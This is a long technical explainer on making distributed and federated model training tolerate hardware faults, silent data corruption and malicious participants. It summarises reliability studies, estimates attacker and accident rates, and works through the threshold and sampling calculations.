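The server can detect many accidental faults without repeated work. It can reject an update that has the wrong length, fails a checksum or contains an infinite or NaN (not a number) value. A single such value can disrupt even the sorting inside a median or trimmed mean, whose guarantees assume ordinary numbers.

A range check rejects implausibly large numbers. If honest values are near 1, a limit of 10 catches a units error that produces 1,000, but it misses an attacker's value of 4 and a sign bug that turns 1 into −1. The operator should set the limit from trusted records, because attackers can shift a limit that depends on the current updates.

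Momentum can hide an error that a range check would have caught. In the earlier example with β = 0.9, a single units error made the participant's average 99.9 too high, and the excess faded slowly. A server that rejects anything more than 10 above the correct value discards the first 22 messages. The next is still 9.8 too high, but the server accepts it, so the fault is no longer detected. The participant should therefore check each gradient before adding it to its average.

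Comparing two computations of the same gradient can catch errors of any size. Suppose a company arranges 20 machines in ten pairs, gives both machines in a pair the same batch and discards any pair whose answers differ. Independent accidents will hardly ever produce the same wrong answer on both machines. But the company also loses the healthy partner of each faulty machine, and two attackers in one pair can agree on a false answer.

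With three attackers and five accidents, the worst case leaves four pairs, one of them false. The lowest possible κ is then 0.5, compared with 2 if the server detects nothing. However, half the machines only repeat work. Duplication also can't catch a bug in software that both machines run, since both will make the same mistake.

### Recomputing a suspicious step

If a participant notices its own error and repeats the calculation correctly before sending anything, the fault no longer counts. In the example with three attackers and five accidents, repairing all five would lower the smallest possible κ to 0.21, compared with 0.33 if the server discarded the five faulty results. Repair also keeps the participant's data in that round's update.

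In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) tested this approach on errors that the hardware doesn't report. They trained language models with 60 million, 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, each on a single graphics processor, and flipped bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications.

Most bit flips did little harm, and only those in the exponent, the part of a number that sets its scale, measurably affected the loss. Faults did much more damage while the processor was computing gradients than while it was computing the model's predictions. The length of the whole gradient was normally about 2, but some faults raised it to between 100 and 10¹⁹, or to infinity.

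Ordinary clipping shortens a long gradient by multiplying it by the maximum length divided by the actual length. If the actual length is infinite, this factor is zero and the whole gradient disappears. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that when many machines average their gradients before clipping, one infinite gradient could waste a step's work on all of them. The optimiser would then update the model using only its memory of earlier gradients.

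Their detector looks at how far each step would move the parameters. It takes the group of parameters with the largest average movement and compares this movement with that of the previous step. Let ΔR be the change, μ the average change during the early part of training and ΔG the increase in the gradient's length. The detector raises an alarm if

ΔR > μ/(α√ΔG),

where a larger α makes it more sensitive. It also raises an alarm whenever the gradient's length is infinite or not a number. After an alarm, the program repeats the step.

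With α = 0.05, a change in movement must be more than 20 times the usual size to raise an alarm if the gradient has grown by 1, but only twice the usual size if it has grown by 100. The formula never raises an alarm if the gradient hasn't grown. A bug that reverses the whole gradient doesn't change its length, so the formula could miss it.

In the main test, the researchers trained each model for 10,000 steps. A fault occurred about once every 100 steps and lasted one to five steps. The table shows the average loss on test data, where lower is better, and the time per step.

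| Model size | Loss without faults | Loss with faults | Loss with faults and recomputation | Seconds per step without and with detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 | 0.98 and 0.99 |
| 350 million | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 | 3.93 and 3.95 |
| 1.3 billion | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 | 11.61 and 11.68 |

Recomputation removed the measurable damage, and detection slowed training by about 1% or less. Without recomputation, the faults set the models back by 3,000 to 4,000 steps, or about 30 to 40 steps per fault. At this sensitivity, the detector raised no false alarms in training without faults. In a separate test on the smallest model, a higher α caught more faults but led to more unnecessary recomputation, while a lower α let through more of the harmful faults.

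The test conditions favoured recomputation because the researchers chose kinds of fault with large effects and switched the faults off while the program repeated a step. A permanently damaged chip might produce the same error again, so an operator would do better to repeat the step on another machine. The tests also did not include several machines training together.

In a distributed system, each machine could run the detector before sending its gradient, which would also identify the faulty machine. If the server ran the detector only on the combined gradient, it could detect a fault but couldn't tell which machine to exclude. An attacker can skip a check that runs on its own machine, so checking there makes accidental faults easier to tolerate but doesn't help against attacks.

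### Checking work by strangers

Some projects train large models on strangers' computers and may pay the owners for their contributions, which gives them a reason to fake work. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for such projects from the company Pluralis Research.

The model is too large for most participants' computers, so each participant holds only a few of its layers. Each participant processes the output of the previous layers and passes the result to the participants holding the next layers. A robust rule for combining gradients doesn't protect these intermediate results, and one bad result can make honest participants further along look faulty.

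SENTINEL places trusted verifiers between the layers. The verifiers keep a running average of the results from all participants with the same layers and test how far each new result is from it, using measures such as average distance and the share of numbers with the opposite sign. If a result fails any test, the verifier reports it and warns the verifiers further along not to blame their own participants. The system adjusts the test limits during training to keep false alarms below a chosen rate, such as 1%.

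These checks use much less computing power than duplicating the work, which would occupy half of the computers. In tests with models of up to four billion parameters and up to 176 participants, they achieved F1 scores above 0.9. The verifiers missed some weak attacks but caught the most damaging ones more reliably.

The system assumes that more than half of the participants with the same layers are honest. It also needs honest participants for the first and last layers, and an initial period without attackers in which to learn what normal results look like.

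SENTINEL excludes a participant after five violations, but removes a violation from the count after 100 steps without another. A computer with a fault every 1,000 steps or so would therefore usually stay, while one with a 2% chance of a fault in each step would reach five violations after roughly 250 steps. However, SENTINEL immediately excludes a participant whose result is 100 times above the limit. A single flipped exponent bit could cause that, so SENTINEL might exclude a computer for one accidental fault but keep a careful attacker.

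Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, instead repeat a random sample of steps, so that whoever trained a model can prove to outsiders which data went into it. The trainer records a short fingerprint of the parameters before and after every step, and a verifier repeats the sampled steps to see whether the results match. For a model with two billion parameters, this method increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

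The method certifies a complete training run, not individual participants, but the arithmetic of randomly checking participants would be similar. If a verifier repeats 1% of a participant's steps, a single false step has a 99% chance of going undetected. The chance of missing every false step falls to 37% if there are 100 and to less than 1% if there are 500. Random checks are therefore good at finding a machine that is often wrong or a participant that regularly skips its work, but they offer little protection against one very harmful update. Dolatabadi and colleagues found that some attacks can ruin training within a few steps.

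### When detection itself goes wrong

If each of 20 honest participants has a 1% chance of a false alarm in every round, the server will discard at least one honest update in about 18% of rounds. These random losses mainly add noise, but a hospital with unusual patients may fail the same check in every round, like the honest minorities discussed earlier.

Tighter limits catch more small errors but discard more honest updates. A tighter limit makes the condition n > 2u + d easier to meet as long as it adds fewer than one false alarm for each additional fault it catches. This comparison ignores the value of the discarded data and treats all undetected faults as equally harmful. Faults that pass a good check are often small enough to count as gradient noise rather than as faults.

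Attackers will adapt to the check. An attacker that sends an obviously bad update, as a broken machine might, loses its influence and uses up only one participant instead of two. It can do more harm by staying just inside the check's limits, so the operator should count every expected attacker as a hidden fault. Only accidents that the check reliably catches should count toward c.

An attacker may also make honest participants look faulty, for example by blocking their connections. With 20 participants and three attackers, the server can lose up to 13 honest updates and n > 2a + c still holds. If the attackers block one more, only three of the remaining six updates are honest, and no robust rule can give a guarantee.

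## Estimate how many accidents and attackers to expect

To use the condition n > 2u + d, an operator has to estimate how many participants will have hidden faults in a round and how many updates the server will discard. Few published figures give either number directly. Companies report how often a training run stops, what share of their chips is defective, or how often a defective chip gives a wrong result, and the operator has to convert each kind of figure differently.

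### How often training stops

Companies train large language models on thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) working in step. If one GPU fails, the whole run usually stops and restarts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model.

*From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 GPUs. It also cites the 419 unexpected interruptions that Meta counted in 54 days while training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a recurring job at Meta on about 32,000 GPUs, and estimates that a job on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes. The table converts these figures to one unit, assuming eight GPUs per server and every GPU in use throughout.

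| Training run | Published figure | Interruptions per 1,000 GPUs per day |
|---|---|---|
| 504 GPUs | 17 in 55 days | 0.61 |
| Llama 3, up to 16,384 GPUs | 419 in 54 days | 0.47 |
| Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 0.29 |
| Meta, 100,000 GPUs | One every 18 minutes | 0.80 |

The lowest and highest rates come from the same paper and differ by a factor of almost three, so an operator who moves to a larger cluster can't assume that the rate per GPU will stay the same. New hardware changes the rate too. According to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), the training-failure rate on Meta's new AMD GPUs fell by more than half from its peak as engineers fixed kinds of failure they had not seen before.

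Most interruptions add nothing to f because no wrong update reaches the model. Salpekar and colleagues propose a system that trains several replicas, each a copy of the model spread over thousands of GPUs. If a GPU fails, only its replica stops and the others continue without it, so the interruption would count as a detected fault. With one failure every 18 minutes, an average of 0.56 replicas would be missing in any round if each took 10 minutes to return.

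In the 32,000-GPU job, 37 of 678 interruptions came from hidden faults, either numerical errors or silent data corruption, in which hardware gives a wrong result without an error signal. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, sometimes after several days of work. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million. Because f counts participants, not incidents, an operator whose participants are servers should start from seven, not 37.

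*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports incidents in 778,135 training jobs over three months. These included 19,968 errors in the software that runs the GPUs, 5,506 jobs that hung, and 148 jobs or restarts in which a value such as the loss became NaN. That is about one NaN incident per 5,300 jobs, but a job may use a few machines or thousands, so we can't convert this to a rate per machine.

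In one month, engineers traced 92 hangs, memory errors and NaN incidents in jobs with more than 2,000 GPUs. Hardware and other infrastructure caused 45 of them, and the users' own code caused 47. An operator who counts only broken machines could miss about half of the accidents, and a bug in shared code can affect every participant at once.

### How many machines miscompute

Several companies have published the share of their hardware that corrupts data silently. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported a few faulty processor cores per several thousand machines. Meta (2025) puts the current rate at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for random bit flips.

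The most detailed figures come from Google. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 1,000 chips per million silently corrupt data because of manufacturing defects that factory tests missed. The number ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across 11 types of computing platform. These are minimum figures because Google's own tests also miss some defective chips.

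Defective chips produce correct outputs most of the time. Mitra and colleagues measured how often they err by adding checks that covered 1% of the running time of thousands of training jobs. Accelerators already known to be defective produced a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, or one in about 45 days of continuous work. If a training step takes 20 seconds, that is one wrong output in nearly 200,000 steps. Altenbernd and colleagues injected faults far more often, at one per 100 steps.

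Testing machines before training removes only some of the bad ones. On one of Google's server platforms, tests before deployment found 12% of the defective machines, and the rest were found in service. Meta's dedicated tests take 45 to 60 days to cover its fleet. Meta also runs quicker checks alongside ordinary work, but a chip may pass every test at first and begin to fail only after months of use. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *SDCs in the Wild* that the small artificial tests in common use miss some faults that appear in real training.

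### What faulty machines do to a model

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent data corruption. They paired each one with a healthy machine and had both train the same model on the same data. Their software fixed the order of the calculations, so healthy machines always produced identical results. Any difference within a pair therefore came from the faulty hardware.

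The experiment had three stages:

- **Single calculations.** The researchers compared the results of each part of the model and replaced the faulty machine's values with the correct ones before continuing.
- **Whole gradients.** They let errors build up within a step, compared the gradients, and then gave both machines the same parameters for the next step.
- **Whole training runs.** They let the faulty machine train without correction.

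The table shows five of the machines. The first two columns of results cover the model's attention layers, which combine information from different words. The last column gives the largest error in the whole gradient, relative to the length of the correct gradient.

| Machine | Share of values that were wrong | Average error of the wrong values, at worst | Largest gradient error |
|---|---|---|---|
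| 11 | 1 in 35 | 318 times the correct value | 5.1% |
| 10 | 1 in 210 | 1,120 times | 1.0% |
| 9 | 1 in 91,000 | 119 times | 1.7% |
| 14 | 1 in 15 billion | 1.1 times | 3.7% |
| 15 | None | None | 0.04% |

Machine 15 made a few errors in other layers. Three of the 15 machines made none in this stage. Errors tended to come in bursts. Machine 14 rarely erred in 4,000 steps of the first stage but produced a wrong gradient at every step of the second. Ma and colleagues think their detailed checks made errors rarer by leaving the chips less busy. If that is right, a machine may fail more often in real training than its test results suggest.

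In the third stage, training a new model on a faulty machine gave almost the same loss as on a healthy one, but the two models' parameters drifted apart. On most machines they drifted at a similar speed, regardless of how often the machine made errors. The researchers suggest that even a small error can change the course of training, after which the parameters keep diverging without further errors.

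They also fine-tuned an existing language model on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. The models' answers differed, but no more than when a healthy machine received the training examples in another order. But on one set of questions, Machine 6's loss jumped near the end of training, and its finished model got every answer wrong, while the healthy machine's model got 91% right.

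The operator should count such a machine toward f unless a check on each update bounds its error, because a small error in one test does not guarantee small errors later. Machine 6 had a gradient error of at most 0.4% in the second stage but still ruined a model in the third. With a bound, the operator could treat the machine as honest and allow for a small extra error, as with a slightly stale update. For example, if 20 participants have similar gradients and one is off by 5.1%, a plain average moves by only about 0.26%. Ma and colleagues also tried checksums on the matrix multiplications, but these did not catch the errors reliably.

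The sample was only 15 machines, all with errors frequent enough for a test to detect. Each machine also trained its model alone. In a distributed run, correct gradients from other participants would dilute the errors.

### From a fleet rate to faulty participants

Suppose a company trains a model on 32,000 GPUs for 54 days, with rounds of 20 seconds. Google's figures give an expected number of faulty participants per round under these assumptions:

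- One GPU in 1,000 is defective, independently of the others, and nobody removes it during the run.
- Each defective GPU produces wrong outputs at random times, at Google's median rate.
- Every wrong output spoils its participant's update in that round, but not in later rounds.
- The server detects none of these faults.

The company then has 32 defective GPUs. Each produces 0.000916 wrong outputs per hour, or about 0.0000051 per round. Together they produce 0.00016 per round, or one wrong output every 34 hours.

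Real training runs roughly match this. For Llama 3, the same calculation predicts about 19 wrong outputs in 54 days. Ma and colleagues note that Meta attributed six interruptions in that time to silent data corruption. Google estimated one such event every week or two while training its Gemini models. The companies' figures leave out any errors that nobody noticed.

The weakest assumption is the median error rate. Half of the defective chips err more often than the median, and some may err far more often. Machine 14, for example, produced a wrong gradient at every step. The last column of the next table shows the extreme case, where every defective GPU errs in every round. The rows differ in what the company treats as a participant.

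| Participant | Number of participants | Faulty in a round, median rate | Faulty at least once in 54 days, median rate | Faulty in a round, extreme case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One GPU | 32,000 | 0.00016 | 22 | 32 |
| Server with 8 GPUs | 4,000 | 0.00016 | 22 | 32 |
| Replica with 2,000 GPUs | 16 | 0.00016 | 12 | 14 |

With 16 replicas, no rule can tolerate more than seven faulty ones. At the median rate, the faults in each round stay well within that limit, which is enough for a theorem that only limits faults per round. But 12 of the 16 replicas would have at least one fault during the run, which is too many for a theorem that requires the same participants to stay honest throughout. In the extreme case, the faults exceed even the per-round limit. If the participants are servers, the worst number in the table is 32 out of 4,000, or less than 1%.

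Google and Meta roughly agree on the number of defective chips, but the two estimates of how often those chips err differ by a factor of 200,000. An operator would therefore learn more by repeating a sample of real training steps on suspect machines than by counting defective chips more accurately.

### Faults on phones and at institutions

Companies such as Google and Apple already use federated learning, in which participants keep their data and send only updates, to improve phone keyboards and speech recognition. Hardware fault rates from data centres are of little use when the participants are phones or hospitals, because most accidents there have other causes. For example, a phone loses its connection, an app sends an update in an old format, or a hospital records patients' weights in the wrong unit.

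Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) write in *Back to the Drawing Board* that, in practice, a distributed learning system for phones may have between a few thousand and billions of participants, and the server asks only a few of them for an update in each round. They expect "a small fraction" of those phones to drop out because of unreliable connections, but they give no rate. For federations of up to 100 institutions, they assume that nobody drops out because each institution has ample computing resources. That is a strong assumption to build into a threshold, since a hospital with ample resources can still have a power cut. The assumption also covers only missing updates, not malformed ones or wrong labels.

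An operator can measure all of these in a trial run:

- **Missing and late updates.** Compare the number of requests with the number of replies that arrive before the deadline.
- **Malformed updates.** Count those that fail the checks on length, format and range.
- **Wrong labels.** Ask experts to label a random sample of each participant's data again. If they find five mistakes in 100 records, the true rate is probably between 2% and 11%.

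A trial without faults only sets an upper limit on the fault rate. If none of 1,000 independent updates is malformed, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. But updates from the same hospital are not independent, because a hospital with a units bug will probably repeat the mistake in every round. For such bugs, the sample size is the number of hospitals. If none of the 20 hospitals in a trial has a bug, up to 14% of similar hospitals could still have one, or nearly three in a federation of 20.

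### How many attackers to expect

Accident rates come from measurements, but an attacker decides how many participants to take over. Shejwalkar and colleagues therefore estimate the number of attackers from what an attack would cost. They argue that research on federated learning has assumed far too many. The papers they review assume that attackers control between 20% and 50% of participants. For systems with very many phones, they consider these limits realistic:

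- At most 0.1% of participants if attackers can change only the data on a device.
- At most 0.01% if attackers must break into the device to change its updates directly.

If a server requests updates from 50 phones in each round, it will receive an average of 0.05 hostile updates per round when 0.1% of phones are hostile, and 10 when 20% are.

Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so controlling 25% of them would take 250 million phones. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and remove their built-in protections. At that price, 250 million phones would cost over $6 billion, while 0.01% of the installations, or 100,000 phones, would cost $2.5 million. The attacker could instead rent a network of hacked phones or build one by compromising a popular app. In every case, the phones would have to escape security checks, and engineers would have to update the malicious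 code whenever the real app changed.

An attacker with that much control could also make money more directly, for example through bank fraud, advertising fraud or ransomware. Shejwalkar and colleagues think anyone who reached 10% or more would probably be an insider at the company. An insider could probably control the server too, in which case no robust rule would help.

These percentages are expert judgements based on surveys and discussions with specialists, not counts of attackers caught. The cost of an attack also depends on the number of phones, so the same percentage costs less in a smaller app. In an app with 10,000 users, 1% of participants is about 100 phones, which would cost only $2,500.

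Few attackers can still do noticeable harm. Shejwalkar and colleagues tested plain averaging on three datasets with attackers at their proposed limits.

| Dataset | Accuracy without attack | With 0.1% changing their data | With 0.01% changing their updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwritten characters) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR10 (small colour photographs) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
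| Purchase (shopping records) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

They conclude that plain averaging is highly robust in practice. Yet in the same paper they call a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a real service, and two results in the last column are worse. Their evidence for simple defences is stronger. With 1% attackers, robust rules lost less than 1% of accuracy in most tests, and limiting the length of each update protected the model about as well as more complicated rules. Even an operator who accepts their low estimate of the number of attackers has good reason not to use plain averaging.

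The estimate also depends on keeping out fake accounts. Because a server counts accounts, an attacker who can run hundreds of them on one computer is no longer limited by the price of $25 per phone. In a system with 1,000 real participants, 250 fake ones would make up 20% of the total. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems already prevent this, and they say that a company with millions of fake accounts should fix its identity checks before it uses federated learning. That advice is sensible, but an operator who hasn't tested those checks can't rely on the 0.1% figure.

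For small federations, the estimate should be a count rather than a percentage, because a single compromised hospital is already 5% of a federation of 20 and 20% of a federation of five. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider direct attacks on updates unlikely here, because the institutions are under contract and professionals maintain their software. The contracts give a hospital's managers a reason to behave, but they don't restrain a dishonest employee or an outsider who breaks into the hospital's network. Breaking into one network may also be much easier than taking over thousands of phones. If no other faults are expected, including one attacker in f̂ raises the lowest possible κ from 0 to only 0.056 with 20 hospitals, but to 0.33 with five.

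The cost argument is weakest for open projects that train models on strangers' computers, such as those for which Dolatabadi and colleagues designed SENTINEL. Anyone can join with their own machine, so an attacker doesn't need to break into anything, and a project that pays for contributions may cover part of the attacker's costs. Attackers may also need to control only a small share of the participants, because each participant holds only a few of the model's layers. Suppose 176 participants form 16 groups of 11, one group for each set of layers. Six attackers who can choose their group would have a majority in it, though they make up only 3.4% of all participants. The operator of such a project should estimate the cost of winning a majority in the smallest group, and assign newcomers to groups at random so that attackers can't choose their group.

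## Calculate the threshold from the rates

To calculate a threshold, the operator needs the fault rates, the number of rounds, and an acceptable risk that at least one round will exceed the threshold. The rates alone are not enough because some rounds will have far more accidents than average by chance, and a longer run is likely to include more of these rounds.

In *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!*, Frank, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) argue that any promise to tolerate up to f faults is really a statement about probability. They study consensus protocols, which keep copies of the same records consistent across several computers. One popular protocol, Raft, works as long as most of the computers do. If each of three computers has a 1% chance of failing, there is a 0.03% chance that two or more fail, so a system that "tolerates one fault" has a 99.97% chance of working.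 The same kind of calculation gives a threshold for distributed learning.

### Twenty participants over 10,000 rounds

Suppose three of 20 participants are attackers throughout the run. In each round, each of the other 17 has a 2% chance of a hidden accidental fault, independently of the others, and a fault affects only the round in which it occurs.

The average is 17 × 0.02 = 0.34 accidents per round. Adding this to the three attackers and rounding up gives f̂ = 4. But 4.5% of rounds have two or more accidents, so about 450 of 10,000 rounds would exceed that threshold.

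The probability of exactly k accidents in a round is

P(k) = C(17, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98¹⁷⁻ᵏ,

where C(17, k) is the number of ways to choose k participants out of 17. For five accidents, this is 6,188 × 0.02⁵ × 0.98¹², or 0.0000155. The probability of five or more also includes the terms for six, seven and so on:

0.00001554 + 0.00000063 + 0.00000002 + … = 0.0000162.

That is about one round in 62,000. The probability that it happens at least once in 10,000 rounds is 1 − (1 − 0.0000162)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 15%. The table shows the result for each threshold.

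| f̂ | Accidents allowed | Chance of more in one round | Chance of more at least once in 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4.5% | Almost 100% |
| 5 | 2 | 0.44% | Almost 100% |
| 6 | 3 | 0.031% | 95% |
| 7 | 4 | 0.0016% | 15% |
| 8 | 5 | 0.000066% | 0.65% |
| 9 | 6 | 0.0000021% | 0.02% |

An operator who accepts a risk of 1% therefore needs f̂ = 3 + 5 = 8. This threshold must allow for about 15 times the average number of accidents. It is only one below the limit for 20 participants, so the accuracy guarantee is weak.

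### What would change the answer

A shorter run can use a lower threshold. At the same 1% risk, f̂ = 7 is enough for about 620 rounds, f̂ = 8 for about 15,000 and f̂ = 9 for about 480,000.

The fault rate matters more, because the operator can't raise the threshold above 9. For 10,000 rounds, the smallest suitable threshold is 7 if the rate is 1%, 8 if it is 2% and 9 if it is 3%. At 4%, even a threshold of 9 carries a risk of 2.2%, so no threshold meets the 1% limit on risk. The rate may also rise during a long run. According to Frank and colleagues, Google and Facebook both found that silent data corruption becomes more frequent as processors age.

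Detecting accidental faults changes the result far more than a better estimate would. As calculated earlier, the system can tolerate 13 accidents alongside three attackers if the server discards every accidental update. At an accident rate of 2%, 14 accidents in one round would practically never happen.

Momentum requires a higher threshold because it carries errors into later rounds. With β = 0.9, the average mostly reflects the last ten rounds, and each of the 17 has an 18% chance of a fault in that time. In about 2.4% of rounds, more than six of them would have had one, which is too many even for f̂ = 9.

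The formula also gives all 17 participants the same rate. If one machine caused all the accidents by failing in 34% of rounds, the average would still be 0.34, but no round would have more than one accident and f̂ = 4 would be enough. Frank and colleagues report that real fault rates vary with a machine's manufacturer, location and age. An operator who knows the separate rates can add participants one at a time. If the next participant fails with probability p, then

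new P(k) = (1 − p) × old P(k) + p × old P(k − 1).

Starting from P(0) = 1 and repeating this step for each participant gives the exact probabilities.

### When the server asks only some participants

In systems with many participants, the server usually asks a random sample of them for updates each round. Faulty participants may form a majority of the sample even though they are a small minority overall.

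Xia, Tao and Li (2021), in *ToFi*, give the example of 100 participants, 20 of them malicious, from which the server samples ten. If all 100 replied, a robust rule could tolerate up to 49 faults. With ten replies it can tolerate only four. Let n̂ be the number of participants in the sample. The probability that exactly j of them are Byzantine is

P(j) = C(f, j) × C(n − f, n̂ − j) / C(n, n̂).

The numerator counts the samples with j of the f Byzantine participants and n̂ − j of the others, and the denominator counts all possible samples. This is the hypergeometric distribution. In the example, it gives a 2.5% chance of five or more malicious participants in a round, so we would expect about 13 such rounds in a run of 500.

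The binomial formula would give 3.3%, because it allows for the same participant being chosen twice in one round, which the server can't do. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (2026) recommends the hypergeometric formula for small populations and treats the binomial one as an approximation for small samples from large populations.

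The same paper considers participants that take part only when they are available. If everyone is available equally often, the hypergeometric formula still applies once the server knows how many have replied. But an attacker may keep its devices available more often than honest ones. If 1% of phones are hostile and always online, while honest phones are available 10% of the time, hostile phones make up about 9% of those available. The operator should use that figure in the calculation.

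### How many participants to sample

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) calculates how many participants the server must sample in each round. If the server samples only one, training is safe only if the sampled participant is honest in every round. With 10% Byzantine participants and 500 rounds, the chance of this is 0.9⁵⁰⁰, which is practically zero.

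For larger samples, they use a standard bound on the hypergeometric distribution. The probability that a fraction α or more of the sample is Byzantine is at most

e^(−n̂ × D(α, f/n)), where D(α, β) = α ln(α/β) + (1 − α) ln((1 − α)/(1 − β)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if α equals β and grows as α rises above β, so a sample with far more Byzantine participants than the population is very unlikely. The probability of exceeding the threshold at least once in T rounds is at most T times the probability for one round. To keep this risk below q, it is therefore enough that

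n̂ × D(f̂/n̂, f/n) ≥ ln(T/q),

with f̂/n̂ between f/n and one half. Sampling every participant also works, because the number of faults is then no longer left to chance.

Both n̂ and f̂ appear in this condition, so the operator can't simply solve it for one of them. Allouah and colleagues prove that a suitable f̂ exists if n̂ is at least

ln(4T/q) / D(½, f/n) + 2,

with the quotient rounded up. In their main example, 15 of 150 participants are Byzantine, training lasts 500 rounds and the accepted risk is 1%. Here D(½, 0.1) is 0.511 and ln(200,000) is 12.2. The quotient is 23.9, so the server should sample at least 24 + 2 = 26 participants.

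The operator then looks for the smallest f̂ that works. With 26 participants in the sample, the divergence must be at least ln(50,000)/26, or 0.416. It is 0.354 for 11 Byzantine participants and 0.429 for 12, so samples with 12 or more are rare enough. A threshold of f̂ = 11 is sufficient because only those samples exceed it. The condition printed in the paper gives 12 because it also counts a sample with exactly f̂ Byzantine participants as a failure, but the researchers use 11 in their experiments.

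Now suppose another 15 participants have a lasting accidental fault, such as an unnoticed units bug. With 30 of 150 participants faulty, D(½, 0.2) falls to 0.223 and the quotient rises to 54.7. The minimum sample is then 55 + 2 = 57, more than twice the 26 needed when only the attackers are counted. An operator who sampled 26 would have no guarantee from this theorem.

Temporary accidents have a smaller effect. If each of the 135 honest participants has an independent 2% chance of a fault in every round, the average share of faulty participants rises from 10% to 11.8%, and the minimum sample rises from 26 to 30.

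The formula is convenient but overestimates the risk. Adding up the hypergeometric probabilities directly shows that with 26 participants and f̂ = 11, the risk over 500 rounds is about 0.001%, not 1%. With the same sample size, f̂ = 9 would keep the risk at about 0.4%. The smallest sample that meets the 1% limit has 15 participants when 15 of the 150 are faulty, and 29 when 30 are faulty. With 30 faulty, increasing the sample from 29 to 30 raises the risk to 1.3%, because both sizes tolerate at most 14 faults but the larger one has one more chance to include a faulty participant.

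*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) argues that the sample sizes required by the 2024 theory are too large for efficient communication. Using the exact sums roughly halves the minimum sample size in both examples, which partly addresses this objection. Allouah and colleagues also prove that below a certain sample size, which grows with the logarithm of T/q, the risk exceeds q whatever f̂ the operator chooses.

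### When larger samples stop helping

At the minimum sample size, the threshold must be a large share of the sample. In the example with 15 faulty participants out of 150, a sample of 26 needs f̂ = 11, which is 42% of the sample. A sample of 75 needs f̂ = 21, or 28%. If the server samples all 150 participants, f̂ = 15 is enough, or 10%. The lowest possible κ is 2.75 for the sample of 26, 0.64 for the sample of 75 and 0.125 for all 150.

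At some point, f̂/n̂ gets close to the true fraction f/n and a larger sample brings little further benefit. Allouah and colleagues prove that this happens by the time the sample reaches

max(1/(½ − f/n)², 3n/f) × ln(4T/q) + 2,

again with the product rounded up. Beyond this size, the part of the error that remains after long training is within a constant factor of the best possible. The table shows both sizes for 1,000 participants, 500 rounds and a 1% risk.

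| Byzantine share | Minimum sample | Sample beyond which the gain is small |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 | 735 |
| 10% | 26 | 369 |
| 20% | 57 | 186 |
| 30% | 143 | 308 |
| 40% | 601 | All 1,000 |

The last column falls at first because a larger true fraction is easier to match closely. A small sample must allow for several times the true fraction when 5% of participants are Byzantine, while at 40% the true fraction is so near one half that it leaves little margin for random variation. The result covers only how the error scales, so some improvement may continue beyond these sizes. In the example with 150 participants, the formula gives 369, which is more than the total, so a larger sample can help until the server asks everyone.

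Allouah and colleagues tested whether a minimum sample size is needed by training a network to recognise handwritten characters. They used 150 participants, 30 of them Byzantine, and a trimmed mean with nearest-neighbour mixing. Training failed with samples of fewer than 30 participants, while the theoretical formula would have required 57. However, whenever a sample contained too many Byzantine participants, they simulated a complete takeover by setting all the model's parameters to zero. The test therefore gives little evidence of how much damage one round with too many ordinary accidents would do.

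They also trained with the calculated settings against four types of attack by 15 Byzantine participants. They used a sample of 26 with f̂ = 11 for 500 rounds on the characters, and a sample of 29 with f̂ = 13 for 1,500 rounds on small colour photographs. The longer run increased the minimum sample by only three, because the minimum depends on the logarithm of the number of rounds.

Sampling also makes it harder to reduce gradient noise with local momentum. In a large system, the server may sample each participant only a few times, so participants have no useful history to average. Allouah and colleagues instead let each participant take K training steps before replying. With suitably small steps, this reduces the noise term in the error from σ² to σ²/K. In their experiments, increasing K from 5 to 35 improved accuracy under the stronger attacks.

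### Limiting the damage from an unlucky sample

An operator who can't use a large enough sample may prefer a method that tolerates an occasional bad round. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) analyses one that clips updates, so a sample with too many Byzantine participants can corrupt a round's result but do only limited harm.

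The method also needs occasional rounds in which far more participants take part. Allouah and colleagues object that an earlier method of this kind requires each round to include everyone with some probability p, and that its error bound grows in proportion to 1/p. If full rounds are rare, the bound may therefore be too large to be useful. Occasional full rounds may be easy to arrange for a company with its own machines, but they are impractical with millions of phones.

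### How one shared fault defeats the calculation

Both calculations treat accidents as independent, but many accidents have a shared cause. For example, eight of the 17 non-attackers among the 20 participants might run the same software, which makes all eight fail together once in 10,000 rounds on average. With the three attackers, at least 11 participants are then faulty in that round, which exceeds the limit of nine.

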